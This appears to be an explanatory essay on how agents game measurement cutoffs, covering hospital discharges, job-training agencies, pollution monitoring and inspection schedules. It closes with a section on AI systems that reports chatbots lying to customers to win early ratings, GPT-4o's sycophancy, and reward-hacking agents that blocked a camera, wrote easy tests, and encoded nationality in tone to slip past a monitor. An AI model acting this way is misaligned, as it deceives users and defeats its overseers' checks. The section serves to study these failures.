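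### Payment schedules without the jump

Both research teams built models of the daily decision to keep or discharge a patient, and used them to predict what would happen under other payment schedules. Eliason and colleagues simulated three:

| Payment schedule | Predicted stays compared with the actual system | Predicted saving for Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| No financial incentive at the threshold | About a week shorter | Over $500 million a year |
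| Higher daily payments and no jump, as MedPAC proposed in 2014 | About a day shorter | About $46 million a year |
| Reported costs plus 5% | Longer | None reported |

The savings cover only the nine most common diagnosis groups, which account for 44% of spending at these hospitals. Paying hospitals their costs plus 5% would remove the spike, but they would then profit from each extra day and have a reason to keep patients longer.

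Einav and colleagues estimated that cutting the lump sum until the jump disappeared would reduce Medicare's payments for a patient's whole course of care by 25%, or about $13,000. It would also cut deeply into hospitals' profits. Some hospitals might close or offer worse care, and the model does not account for those effects. They therefore looked for payment schedules that would leave a hospital's profits unchanged if it kept discharging patients on the same days. The best of these would save Medicare 4.5% and raise hospitals' profits by 5.1%, because hospitals would no longer have to spend money on unnecessary days to earn the lump sum.

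Medicare has since changed the payments but kept the threshold. MedPAC's *Long-term care hospitals payment system* (2024) still lists a short-stay rule at five-sixths of the average stay, and separate "site-neutral" rates for patients who do not meet stricter criteria. During the changeover, hospitals received a blend of the standard and site-neutral rates for some patients. *Did Site-Neutral Payment for Long-Term Care Hospitals Reduce Financial Incentives* (2025) compares how hospitals timed discharges for those patients and for patients at the standard rate. If hospitals respond to the size of the lump sum, as Eliason and colleagues found, a blended rate that reduces the lump sum should also reduce the spike in discharges.

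### Job training agencies that chose when to be measured

Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, more than 620 local agencies trained poor and unemployed Americans with federal money. The Department of Labor judged each agency mainly by the share of trainees who had a job on their termination date, the day the agency officially closed their case. Agencies that beat the standard for the year received extra funding. Training had no natural end date, so the department let agencies choose the termination date, up to 90 days after a trainee's last service.

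An agency could therefore close the case of anyone who had a job when training ended and wait for everyone else. It closed each remaining case when the trainee found work, or on day 90 if they hadn't. The economists Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke found this pattern in data from a national study of the program. They calculate that 47.0% of trainees would have counted as employed if agencies had reported on the last day of training, compared with the official figure of 58.3% (in Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, *The Performance of Performance Standards*, 2011).

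The additional jobs were real, but the official rate was measured at a favorable time. About a quarter of the trainees who had a job when they left the program no longer held it three months later, but the agency had already recorded them as successes.

Agencies also timed cases around the end of the program year in June. By then an agency had a stock of trainees who had finished within the past 90 days and had no job. It could close their cases now or leave them for next year. If it has closed N cases so far, E of them with a job, and must reach an employment rate of S, the number of unemployed cases it can close without losing the award is:

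n = E/S − N

In the invented example below, the standard is 64% and the agency has closed 200 cases, with 20 unemployed trainees waiting.

| Employed so far | Rate before the last day | Unemployed cases to close now | Final rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 72% | All 20 | 65.5% |
| 132 | 66% | 6 | 64.1% |
| 120 | 60% | All 20 | 54.5% |

The first agency can close all 20 cases and still meet the standard. The second closes six and holds back the other 14. The third has already missed the standard, so it closes all its cases now to avoid carrying any failures into the next year. Courty and Marschke found that real agencies behaved this way, closing unemployed trainees' cases sooner at the end of the year when the agency was far above or far below the standard than when it was near it. This timing seems unlikely to have helped the trainees.

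*An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004), the original report of the test, concluded that timing terminations to inflate performance figures also damaged the program's real purpose. Training raised earnings less at agencies that timed terminations more. Agencies were more likely to cut training short in June, and people who trained in June gained less. The department therefore could not have solved the problem just by discounting the inflated figures.

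A weakness of the comparison between agencies is that bad results could cause the timing as well as result from it. An agency with poor training has more unemployed trainees at the end and so more reason to wait. The June results are more convincing, since poor training alone would not explain why an agency did worse in the month when its award was at stake.

### Regulators and agencies adapt to each other

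The Department of Labor introduced the 90-day limit to stop an earlier form of manipulation. Under the previous training program, agencies had kept some trainees on their books for two or three years after last seeing them. After the limit took effect, agencies learned to exploit the 90 days it allowed. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) traces how the department and the agencies reacted to each other over two decades.

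In 1990 the department began measuring employment and earnings over the three months after termination. The change made the exact termination date less important and was meant to encourage training with lasting benefits. In early 1994 Courty and Marschke surveyed managers at 13 agencies. Nine of the 11 who answered the relevant question said staff now kept in touch with trainees until the three months were over. One agency called trainees in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13. Others paid for childcare, transport or clothes, or pressed employers to keep a trainee on, but stopped after the thirteenth week.

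Some of that support may have helped people settle into a job. But agencies had also moved their attention from one known date to another. In 2000, a new law extended the follow-up to six months and added a comparison of trainees' earnings before and after the program. Courty and Marschke thought the longer period would reduce manipulation but give managers slower feedback. They thought the underlying problem was that agencies knew the measurement date, and suggested choosing it at random.

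Courty and Marschke interpret the sequence as learning by trial and error. Staff who run a program every day discover how to influence a measure in ways its designers could not have foreseen. A measure may then track real success less closely once someone attaches a reward to it. In later work, summarized in Heckman and colleagues' book, Courty and Marschke found some evidence of this decline after the department introduced the three-month measures. They acknowledge that politics may have influenced one change. Companies that sold classroom training had lobbied against a measure of cost per employed trainee, which the department dropped in 1990. Agencies then offered more classroom training, which was expensive and raised earnings less than other kinds of training.

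### Sales at year-end and deaths after surgery

Salespeople can also influence dates, by asking a customer to sign in December instead of January. The economist Paul Oyer tested for this in 1998 by comparing similar companies whose fiscal years end in different months, to separate the effect of the fiscal year from that of the seasons. Heckman and colleagues' book reports that sales varied more at the end of each company's fiscal year, when bonuses come due, than in the middle. The pattern doesn't show whether this was displacement, because salespeople may have worked harder as the deadline approached instead of moving the dates of sales.

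Death after surgery is much harder to schedule. Hospitals and insurers often judge surgeons by the share of patients who die within 30 days. According to a 2015 memo from the National Quality Forum, an organization that endorsed health care measures, the developers of one such measure acknowledged anecdotes about doctors who supported very ill patients until day 30 and only then discussed withdrawing care. *Treat the patient or the data point?* quotes a researcher named Maxwell, who thinks a bump in deaths at about that time probably comes from complex patients who spend weeks in intensive care before their doctors and family decide whether to continue life support. The doctor partly controls when that conversation happens.

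A larger study, *Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity*, found no such bump in deaths on days 31–35 among 1.7 million surgical patients at 158 hospitals, either overall or at any single hospital. All of these hospitals had at least 100 patients who stayed 30 days or longer, so their staff would have had the most opportunities to wait. With 158 comparisons, a few hospitals would look suspicious by chance, so the test for single hospitals had to be strict and could have missed small effects.

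The two accounts are compatible if the practice exists but involves few patients. *In-hospital mortality after cardiac surgery* (2014) found that most hospital deaths after heart surgery come in the first week and few after a long stay. Therefore, only a small share of deaths fall close enough to day 30 for anyone to time them.

The measure that the National Quality Forum was reviewing also removes much of the temptation to delay a death past day 30. It counts deaths outside the hospital only within 30 days, but it counts deaths in the hospital whenever they occur. If a doctor keeps a patient alive until day 31 and then withdraws support, the death still counts if the patient is still in the hospital.

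### What an agent needs to exploit a boundary

These cases suggest that displacement occurs only when the agent knows where the boundary is, can influence the event's date or label, and gains more than it loses by moving the event.

| Event | Who or what sets the date | Gain from moving it | Evidence of timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge from a long-term care hospital | The hospital | About $13,500 | Large spike |
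| Closing a trainee's case | The agency, within 90 days | A better chance of extra funding | Employment rate 11 points higher |
| Sale near year-end | The salesperson and the customer | A bonus | More variable sales at year-end |
| Death after surgery | Mostly the illness | A better published death rate | A reported bump, but none at 158 hospitals |
| Unplanned readmission | Mostly the illness and the patient | Up to $40,000 in the hypothetical example | Almost none |

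In every row, the agents knew the boundary and had something to gain. They differed most in how much control they had over the date. But hospitals, job agencies and sales departments also differ in many other ways, so the table alone cannot prove that control is the reason.

Long-term care hospitals provide a cleaner comparison because they can schedule some discharges but not deaths. Eliason and colleagues found the clearest spike at the threshold among patients who went home, the easiest kind of discharge to arrange. Deaths in the same hospitals were unrelated to the payment, even though the threshold and the lump sum were the same.

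The timing of readmissions also responds to a cutoff when hospitals can control it. If a patient moves from a long-term care hospital to an ordinary hospital and returns within nine days, Medicare treats the two long-term care stays as one. According to MedPAC, the limit is 27 days for a patient who goes to a rehabilitation facility and 45 days for one who goes to a nursing facility. If the patient returns after the limit, Medicare pays the long-term care hospital again. Government inspectors found 59 of these hospitals readmitting unusually many patients just after the limit.

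Control over the label can replace control over the date, as it did when hospitals placed returning patients under observation.

Ethical concerns can also discourage people from moving an event across a time threshold. Nonprofit hospitals were offered the same lump sum as for-profit ones but responded less, perhaps because their staff were more reluctant to keep patients in the hospital without a medical reason. A surgeon would have to be willing to prolong a dying patient's treatment to improve a statistic.

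### Why a payoff without a jump helps

Designers can change what the agent gains by crossing the boundary, though they often cannot hide the boundary or take away the agent's control. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom made the classic argument for changing this gain in 1987. In their model, results depend on effort and luck, and the agent adjusts its effort during the period as it sees results come in. Under certain assumptions, including that the agent's attitude to risk does not change as it gets richer, the best contract pays a fixed amount plus a constant rate for each unit of the total result.

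Under a constant rate, an extra unit is worth the same whenever it is produced and however good the earlier results were. An all-or-nothing bonus makes the last few units before the target extremely valuable and every other unit worthless. That is why a training agency near its standard held back failures that an agency far from its standard would report at once. If the department had paid $500 for every trainee with a job, an agency could not have gained by moving an unemployed trainee from June to July.

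The training provider would still have gained by waiting up to 90 days for each trainee to find work. The year-end award created one jump in the payoff, and measuring each trainee on a single day created another. Paying for each week worked over a long period would shrink the second jump, because each week would add only a little to the total.

The HRRP penalty rises steadily above its threshold, much as Holmström and Milgrom would recommend, but a readmission still counts fully through day 30 and not at all afterward. A designer could instead make a readmission count gradually less as time since discharge increases.

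In the earlier invented example, an event within 30 days cost the agent $1,100, and delaying it cost $200 a day. Suppose the charge instead fell evenly from $1,100 at discharge to zero on day 60. One day of delay would then save about $18, so the agent would never pay $200 for it. Under the fixed cutoff, a day of delay could save the full $1,100.

A gradual decline works only if waiting costs the agent more per day than it saves. Waiting costs long-term care hospitals almost nothing, so paying them costs plus 5% removes the spike but makes stays longer. A gradual decline also doesn't prevent most relabelling. At $500 an event, the agent in the example would still relabel everything due in the first 32 days.

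## Does it help to make measurement unpredictable?

Unpredictable measurement usually helps, because an agent cannot time its behavior around a date it doesn't know. In field trials in Chile and India, inspections at changing times or places worked better than inspections on a fixed schedule. But a secret date doesn't stop agents from learning how to fool an inspector. And where inspections are rare and penalties are small, announcing an inspection can deter more than keeping it secret.

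### Cleaner air every sixth day

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the amount of particulate matter, such as soot and dust, in outdoor air. Counties that exceed the limits face stricter rules for their factories and can lose federal highway money. Measuring these particles mostly means collecting filters by hand and analyzing them in a laboratory, so the EPA lets many monitoring sites run only every sixth day. It publishes each year's monitoring dates in advance.

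Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, checked the air on the five unmeasured days of each six-day cycle with a NASA satellite that estimates particle pollution from how particles scatter and absorb sunlight. Across 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013, pollution was 1.6% higher on unmeasured days than on measured ones, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Pollution was similar on all five unmeasured days and lower only on the measured day.

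Comparing inspected days with uninspected ones is often misleading because inspectors tend to visit when they suspect a problem, but here the calendar fixed the dates in advance. A six-day cycle also passes through every day of the week, so weekends can't explain the gap, and it is hard to think of anything else that would change on the EPA's schedule. Zou found no gap at sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 sites that mostly followed the same calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. In 490 cases where a site closed, the gap was about 2.1% while the site operated and disappeared afterward, even though the calendar continued elsewhere.

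The gap was largest when a county had the most to gain. It exceeded 7% after a month in which fine particles had averaged more than 15 micrograms per cubic meter, the annual limit at the time, and it disappeared when pollution was far below the limit. Local governments see the previous month's readings, which factories usually don't. Many of these governments issue "Action Day" warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy, and they were 10% more likely to issue one on a measured day. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many jobs in wood products, an industry that runs at about 60% of capacity and so has room to move production by a day. Moving production would be expensive for power plants, which often run around the clock.

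When a site closed, pollution rose on what had been the measured days and hardly changed on the others. Polluters had apparently been cutting emissions on measured days without making up for it later. This differs from displacement, which would have made the other five days dirtier, but the readings still didn't represent those days. If ground-level pollution follows the satellite's measure, a 1.6% gap makes a county's recorded average about 1.3% too low. A county with a true average of 15.1 would then record 14.9 and meet the limit.

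Daily measurement would close the gap. By a 1993 EPA estimate, it costs about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for measuring every sixth day. Switching roughly 600 sites would add $12 million a year to the $48 million cost of the whole network. Measuring every third day might be enough in most places. The gap at sites on that schedule was under 0.3% and indistinguishable from zero, though Zou found a response at those far from any daily monitor. Random dates would be harder to arrange, because staff need notice to collect and analyze the filters. Zou also doubts that a random calendar drawn up in advance would stay secret from local polluters.

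### Fish inspectors on random days

Economists have tested random inspection dates in Chile, which bans the sale of hake, a popular and overfished species, every September while the fish reproduce. Most vendors rotate among several outdoor markets each week on a fixed schedule called a circuit. For the 2015 ban, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (*Slippery Fish*, 2022) worked with the national fisheries agency to randomize inspections across 106 circuits.

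Inspectors stayed away from 23 of the circuits and visited the other 83. In 39 of those they followed a predictable schedule, such as Monday and Wednesday at 9 a.m., and in 44 the day changed from week to week. The researchers also varied the frequency. Inspectors went to 49 circuits once a week and to 34 more often, typically twice. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

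Vendors were unlikely to admit to breaking the law, so the researchers sent 29 mystery shoppers to try to buy hake. Most were women between 40 and 50, like the typical customer. They asked for hake even when none was on display, and discovered two tricks. Some vendors kept the fish in a cooler behind the price board. Others put it on ice and claimed it dated from August, before the ban, though many vendors admitted to the shoppers that it was fresh. The second trick is a form of relabelling, and it worked because inspectors were much less likely to fine a vendor for "frozen" hake.

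Inspections reduced the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake by 17.8 percentage points. Counting hidden and frozen hake as well, the reduction was 13.0 points and no longer statistically significant. On this broader measure, the type of schedule made a large difference:

| Inspection schedule | Change in stalls selling any hake, in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | −6.0 | 8.3 |
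| Unpredictable | −19.2 | 9.4 |
| High frequency | −7.0 | 9.5 |
| Low frequency | −16.2 | 9.0 |

The gap between predictable and unpredictable inspections is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.036). Vendors who could predict the visits shifted their hake sales to the markets and weekdays that inspectors skipped, and were less likely to hide the fish there. This part of the evidence is weaker because the agency chose which markets in a circuit to visit.

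Unpredictable visits cost more because inspectors have to be on call for longer. The researchers also tested a cheaper approach without inspectors. Letters, flyers and posters asking shoppers to respect the ban reduced sales by about 13 points, and where the campaign ran without inspections, the mystery shoppers found no hidden or frozen hake. Chile's government later expanded the campaign.

### Why extra inspections can teach evasion

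More frequent inspections appear to have worked less well than less frequent ones. The difference could easily be due to chance, which would produce a gap at least this large more than one time in four. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's explanation is that vendors learn from each visit how often inspectors come and how to fool them.

In their model, a vendor estimates the probability p of an inspection from what has happened so far:

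p = (a + Y) / (a + b + n)

Y is the number of inspections the vendor has seen in n market days. The numbers a and b describe the vendor's starting belief, as if the vendor had already seen a inspections in a + b days. Each day, the vendor picks the best of three options:

- Selling openly earns v − pF on average.
- Selling from hiding earns v − c − pF(1 − g).
- Selling no hake earns nothing.

Here v is the day's profit from hake, F is the fine, c is the cost of hiding the fish, and g is the probability that hiding fools an inspector. The model's main assumption is that g rises with every inspection, as the vendor learns, for example, that inspectors rarely open the coolers at the back.

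Suppose a day's hake is worth $20, the fine is $200 and hiding costs $3. The vendor works six days a week and starts with a = 1 and b = 19, a belief that inspectors come on 5% of days. Hiding works at most 10% of the time after three visits, 20% after four, 45% after six and 65% after eight. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| End of week | One visit a week: belief | Choice | Two visits a week: belief | Choice |
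|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | Sells openly | 11.5% | Stops |
| 2 | 9.4% | Sells openly | 15.6% | Stops |
| 3 | 10.5% | Stops | 18.4% | Stops |
| 4 | 11.4% | Stops | 20.5% | Sells from hiding |

After eight visits, the vendor in the last column expects more inspections than ever. Selling openly would lose about $21 a day on average, but selling from hiding now earns nearly $3 a day. Frequent inspections stop sales sooner but also become ineffective sooner.

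The mystery shoppers' reports fit this pattern. Vendors in the two frequency groups behaved alike at the start of the month, but by the end those visited more often were selling more hake. In the last week, nearly 70% of the inspected stalls that still sold hake hid it or passed it off as frozen, and after a fourth visit almost all of them did.

In the researchers' simulations, frequent visits eventually work better than infrequent ones. Hiding never works every time, so once vendors have learned all they can, visiting more often just leads to more fines. The case for infrequent visits therefore applies mainly to short campaigns like the one-month ban. A more direct remedy would be to make inspectors harder to fool. If they opened every cooler and fined vendors for frozen hake, which the ban also covers, vendors would learn much less useful information from each visit.

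### Rotating checkpoints in Rajasthan

In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024) ran a randomized trial of drunk-driving checkpoints with the police in the Indian state of Rajasthan, covering 40 police stations in 2010 and 183 in 2011. The police used breathalyzers, which drivers have few ways to fool. Police chiefs first ranked the three best places in their area to catch drunk drivers. Some stations then held every checkpoint at the best place, on the best night of the week where possible. Others moved among all three places on random nights. A third group carried on as before, with almost no checks. The campaigns lasted one to three months, with one to three checkpoints a week.

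During the campaign and the 90 days after it, nighttime accidents fell by 17% and nighttime deaths by 25% across all the stations that held checkpoints. Most of the improvement came from the rotating ones, where accidents fell by 35% and deaths by 36%. The effects of fixed checkpoints were much smaller and not statistically significant. The difference between the two methods was significant for accidents but not for deaths. (The paper's abstract attributes the 17% and 25% to rotating checkpoints alone, but its results section gives them for both kinds together.)

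Drivers evidently learned where the fixed checkpoints were. Officers there caught fewer drunk drivers per night when they held checks more often, which did not happen at rotating checkpoints. Officers at rotating checkpoints also caught about 10% more drunk drivers per night, despite spending much of their time on less promising roads, though that difference could be due to chance.

Fixed checkpoints reduced drunk driving on a nearby road too, rather than simply pushing drunk drivers onto it. After the campaign, police held one last check at the second-best location in each area. Where they had previously checked only the best road, they found 32% fewer drunk drivers than in areas without a campaign. Drivers who met police on one road may have suspected that they were on the other too. The effect lasted only about 39 days. Where checkpoints had rotated, police found 63% fewer drunk drivers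 at the last check.

Stations with more frequent checks seemed to have larger falls in accidents, in contrast to the result in Chile, though Banerjee and colleagues consider the estimates too noisy to say much about the relationship. The results probably differ because drivers learn from a checkpoint that the police are active, but learn little that would help them pass the breath test. They can respond only by changing their route or by not driving drunk, and rotating the checkpoints makes changing route less useful.

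### Keeping the scoring secret

A designer can also hide which measures count. English hospitals learned to exploit published lists of performance indicators, and two critics proposed making the scoring partly random so that managers would prepare for everything, like students facing an unseen exam. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when this kind of secrecy is beneficial.

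In one model, a worker divides effort between two tasks and knows which is easier. The employer does not know, but wants a balance of both. Suppose the worker has ten hours and earns $50 an hour on either task. The worker spends all ten on the easier one and earns $500. Now suppose one task pays $80 an hour and the other $20, and the worker learns which is which only after finishing. Ten hours on the easier task would earn either $800 or $200, while five hours on each would earn a certain $500. A worker who dislikes risk therefore has a reason to split the time.

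The average is $500 in every case, so a worker who cares only about the average still spends all ten hours on the easier task, even when the weights are secret. Workers who dislike risk will also want higher pay for accepting secrecy. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent scheme is better than secrecy if the worker has no private information about the tasks, if the worker is not risk-averse enough to balance their effort, or if the employer has too little need for balance. Secret weights have the clearest advantage when the worker only slightly prefers one task, because a little uncertainty is then enough to even out the effort.

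A model and laboratory experiment in *ambiguous enforcement* (2020) suggest that police trying to minimize crime should hide their plans from offenders who dislike uncertainty and reveal them to offenders who like it.

### When it is better to announce the schedule

Inspectors who keep secret what they will check spread the threat of inspection thinly over everything they might check. If the threat is weak to begin with, it may not change anyone's behavior anywhere. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, illustrates this with police deciding whether to reveal their locations to drivers.

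Suppose the police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road, and a driver gains $5 from speeding along each mile. If drivers don't know which miles are being watched, speeding along any mile carries a 10% chance of a fine.

| Fine per mile | Expected fine if the location is secret | Miles of speeding if secret | Miles of speeding if announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $3 | 100 | 90 |
| $80 | $8 | 0 | 90 |

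With the low fine, a secret location deters nobody, while announcing it slows drivers for ten miles. With the high fine, secrecy stops speeding along the whole road. These numbers are invented. Lazear applies the same reasoning to school tests. Students who find learning very hard may study nothing if any of 100 topics could come up, so it is better to tell them which ten the test will cover. Students who learn easily will study more if they aren't told which topics will be covered.

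Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, extend the argument to inspectors who can watch everyone a little or some people a lot. In their example, half of 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other half would commit one unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, nobody is certain to be caught, and 50 people commit crimes. If they announce that they will check all 50 people with brown eyes and nobody with blue eyes, only the 25 blue-eyed would-be criminals commit crimes.

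If the police check a fraction p of people and the penalty is T, the people who offend are those who would gain more from the crime than the expected penalty, pT. If each extra check always deters fewer people than the one before, the police should spread their checks evenly. If checks do little until they become frequent, the police can do better by dividing people into two groups and checking one much more than the other. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that the best plan never needs more than two groups.

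Police in East Flanders, Belgium, announce radar checks in advance and move them from one stretch of road to another. Eeckhout and colleagues studied checks on 6.5 million cars there between 2000 and 2003. They estimated that the value of the lives saved by a little more enforcement was close to its cost, so the police were spending about the right amount.

Announced crackdowns work only if people can't easily move to the group that nobody is checking. Citizens can't change their eye color, but the Chilean vendors could sell at another market and the drivers in Rajasthan could take another road. The best campaign also depends on what people believe about enforcement. Banerjee and colleagues simulated different campaigns and found that the best one in Rajasthan would last 100 days, long enough to convince drivers that police were checking every road. If drivers had already understood how the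 police operated, the best campaign would have lasted only 20 days, with 90% of checkpoints on the most popular road.

Predictable checks are therefore better when the aim is to change agents' behavior, the designer can run too few checks to make the threat of a surprise one credible, and agents can't easily shift their behavior to times or places that aren't checked. They work poorly when the aim is to learn how agents behave the rest of the time.

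Air pollution monitoring has both aims. Under the published calendar, cutting pollution on a measured day is certain to improve a county's record. Under a secret random schedule of the same frequency, any given day would have only a one in six chance of being measured. A county might then cut pollution every day or not at all, depending on the cost. If it chose not to, the air would be slightly dirtier than under the published calendar. But the EPA would have an unbiased average and could impose stricter rules on counties that now pass only because their measured days are cleaner than the rest.

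## What do AI systems do when harm falls outside what is measured?

AI systems often do worse on outcomes that nobody scores, and training can cause this even if a system has no information about where the measurement stops. In one experiment, chatbots trained on ratings given before customers saw the product learned to mislead them. Some language models change their behavior abruptly at an end date stated in their instructions. But much of the evidence shows systems neglecting unmeasured outcomes rather than shifting harm into them. The closest counterpart to the hospitals' day-30 test is a ten-round game.

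Most of these systems are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning. The model generates responses, a person or another program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If harm appears only after the scoring, training does not discourage it, whether or not the model has information about the cutoff. A different problem arises when a model infers during a test what the test checks or when it ends, and acts on that. The kind of secrecy that helped Chile's fish inspectors would make a cutoff harder for a model to exploit, but it would not correct training that ignores late harm.

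### Ratings before and after the purchase

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what happens when feedback comes too early. In their main experiment, a chatbot advises a customer in an online shop. The customer needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution on a television, and has three products to choose from. The chatbot has the full list of features, but the customer has to ask about them. The customer then buys one or leaves without buying.

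The researchers scored the true value of each decision. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 for a suitable television when the cheapest one costs $800 scores 0.8.

The team trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, with two kinds of feedback. The rater gave one kind right after the conversation and the other after also seeing the outcome, such as whether the television had 8K resolution. A larger language model played the customer and the rater, and simulated the outcomes.

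In simplified form, the two ratings are:

early rating = Σ b(s) × U(s)

later rating = Σ p(s) × U(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as the television having or lacking 8K resolution, and U(s) is the value of the purchase in that state. The customer's beliefs after the conversation are b(s), which the chatbot can influence. The probabilities p(s) come from information the conversation cannot change.

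Suppose no television in the shop has 8K resolution, but the chatbot says that one does, and the customer is 90% sure it is true. If a suitable television at that price is worth 0.8, the purchase seems to be worth 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.62. Its true value is −1. An honest answer would have led the customer to buy nothing, for a value of 0. Early ratings therefore favor the lie, 0.62 to 0, and later ratings favor the truth, 0 to −1. (These numbers are invented.)

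The trained models behaved as this calculation predicts. As the chatbot trained on early feedback, satisfaction rose but the true value of customers' decisions fell below zero. In one example, this chatbot said that two of the products had 8K resolution when none did. The chatbot trained on later feedback correctly said that none did. Early feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered true value in repeat experiments with restaurant recommendations and course advice.

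Liang and colleagues then tried the shopping chatbots on 200 people:

| Average result | Trained on early feedback | Trained on later feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that asked for ratings at the end of the chat would have found the two chatbots about equally good. For the chatbot trained on early feedback, those ratings did not correlate significantly with the true value of the decision.

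An honest chatbot disappoints the customer during the conversation, when it can affect the rating, while a dishonest one in effect delays the disappointment until after the rating. The harm also grows, because by then the customer has paid for the wrong television. This can happen even if the model has no information about when the rating takes place, because training reinforced the answers that scored well.

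The experiment gives stronger evidence of cause than the hospital records do because the researchers chose when feedback was given, but it covers only small models and harms that are easy to check. Later feedback also misses some harms. In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing more about the products, so they could not use their second rating to penalize a chatbot that had talked them out of a good purchase.

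### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. After an update to GPT-4o, one of the models used in ChatGPT, the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. It also fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28.

OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The company promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

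OpenAI's fuller account a few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), suggests that timing was only part of the problem. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thought that this reward, along with changes involving ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and more recent data, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so nobody can say how much of the problem came from the early feedback. Some users may also enjoy flattery for months, in which case asking them later would not help.

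OpenAI's tests before release covered only a short period, and none specifically measured sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the good results from users.

OpenAI noticed the problem within about two days of finishing the release, so at least some of it appeared quickly. A direct test for sycophancy could have caught it without a longer evaluation window, and OpenAI said it would add one. The episode is a case of neglect, because training rewarded agreeable answers and OpenAI did not test for the harm they could do. Neither account describes the model moving harm to where OpenAI was not looking.

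### How longer horizons can teach exploits

Rewarding a model for later results can teach it to arrange those results, even though it seems like the natural remedy. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied this problem in multi-step reward hacking, where a model gets a high score through a series of actions that its designers would not want.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for the rewards that follow it. Their alternative, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), gives credit only for the immediate reward and for an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later:

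- Ordinary training chooses the action at step i to maximize rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T.
- MONA chooses it to maximize rᵢ + aᵢ.

Here r is the reward at each step, T is the last step, and a is the overseer's approval. The formula leaves out the discounting of later rewards that ordinary training often uses. The overseer still thinks about the future, but the model gets no extra reward for causing outcomes the overseer did not foresee.

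In the simplest experiment, an agent on a grid earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going into the hole, so the agent should earn the point only once. But the agent can block the camera with one box, which keeps the evaluation window open, and then push both boxes into the hole. If the intended route takes 10 steps and the one that blocks the camera takes 30 (invented numbers), they score 0.90 and 1.70.

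An agent trained to look only one step ahead did not block the camera. Blocking became more likely as the researchers lengthened the optimization horizon, the number of future steps whose rewards count in training. But when the overseer's judgments were poor, agents with a short horizon failed to complete the task at all. Even with very noisy judgments, agents trained with some intermediate horizons completed the task without cheating.

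Farquhar and colleagues found the same problem in language models. In one task, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which had to pass those tests. It earned points for correct tests, but nobody checked whether they covered the difficult cases. Ordinary training taught it to write correct tests that were very easy to pass, followed by poor programs. With MONA the model earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of thorough tests. The model with ordinary training had chosen which cases entered the window, much as a hospital can by placing frail patients under observation on their first visit. (The researchers had first instructed the model to be a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, so the task is somewhat artificial.)

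A loan task looks more like relabelling. The model had to rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then approve or reject the loan using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and its decisions followed nationality. The tone of the text now conveyed the applicant's nationality, and the monitor did not penalize tone.

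However, the penalty was probably not the cause. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model still hid the information in the tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

Liang and colleagues want raters to see the outcome before giving feedback, so that a model gains nothing by raising false hopes. Farquhar and colleagues instead want overseers to judge the plan without seeing the outcome, which removes the model's incentive to manipulate it. When Farquhar's team replaced the overseer's approval in the loan task with the decisions of a second, unchanging model, the hidden signals returned, because the first model learned to influence the second through its summaries.

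These results are compatible because nothing the chatbot said in the shopping experiment could change whether a television had 8K resolution, whereas the summary in the loan task could change the decision that determined the reward. Later feedback therefore seems to help when the model cannot tamper with what it will be judged on. MONA does not stop a model from winning approval with a single false answer, and Farquhar and colleagues say it cannot solve sycophancy. They do not recommend it for today's systems, since it could prevent a model from learning good strategies that people don't understand.

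### Tests that cover too few cases

Models can also exploit a test while they are taking it. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) is a set of 134 tasks on which coding agents, language models that can edit files and run commands, work for at least 12 hours. The agents can repeatedly submit their work to a hidden judge and receive feedback. While building the tasks, the developers looked for ways agents could raise their scores without the intended skill.

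| Task | How the agent raised its score | Judge's score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
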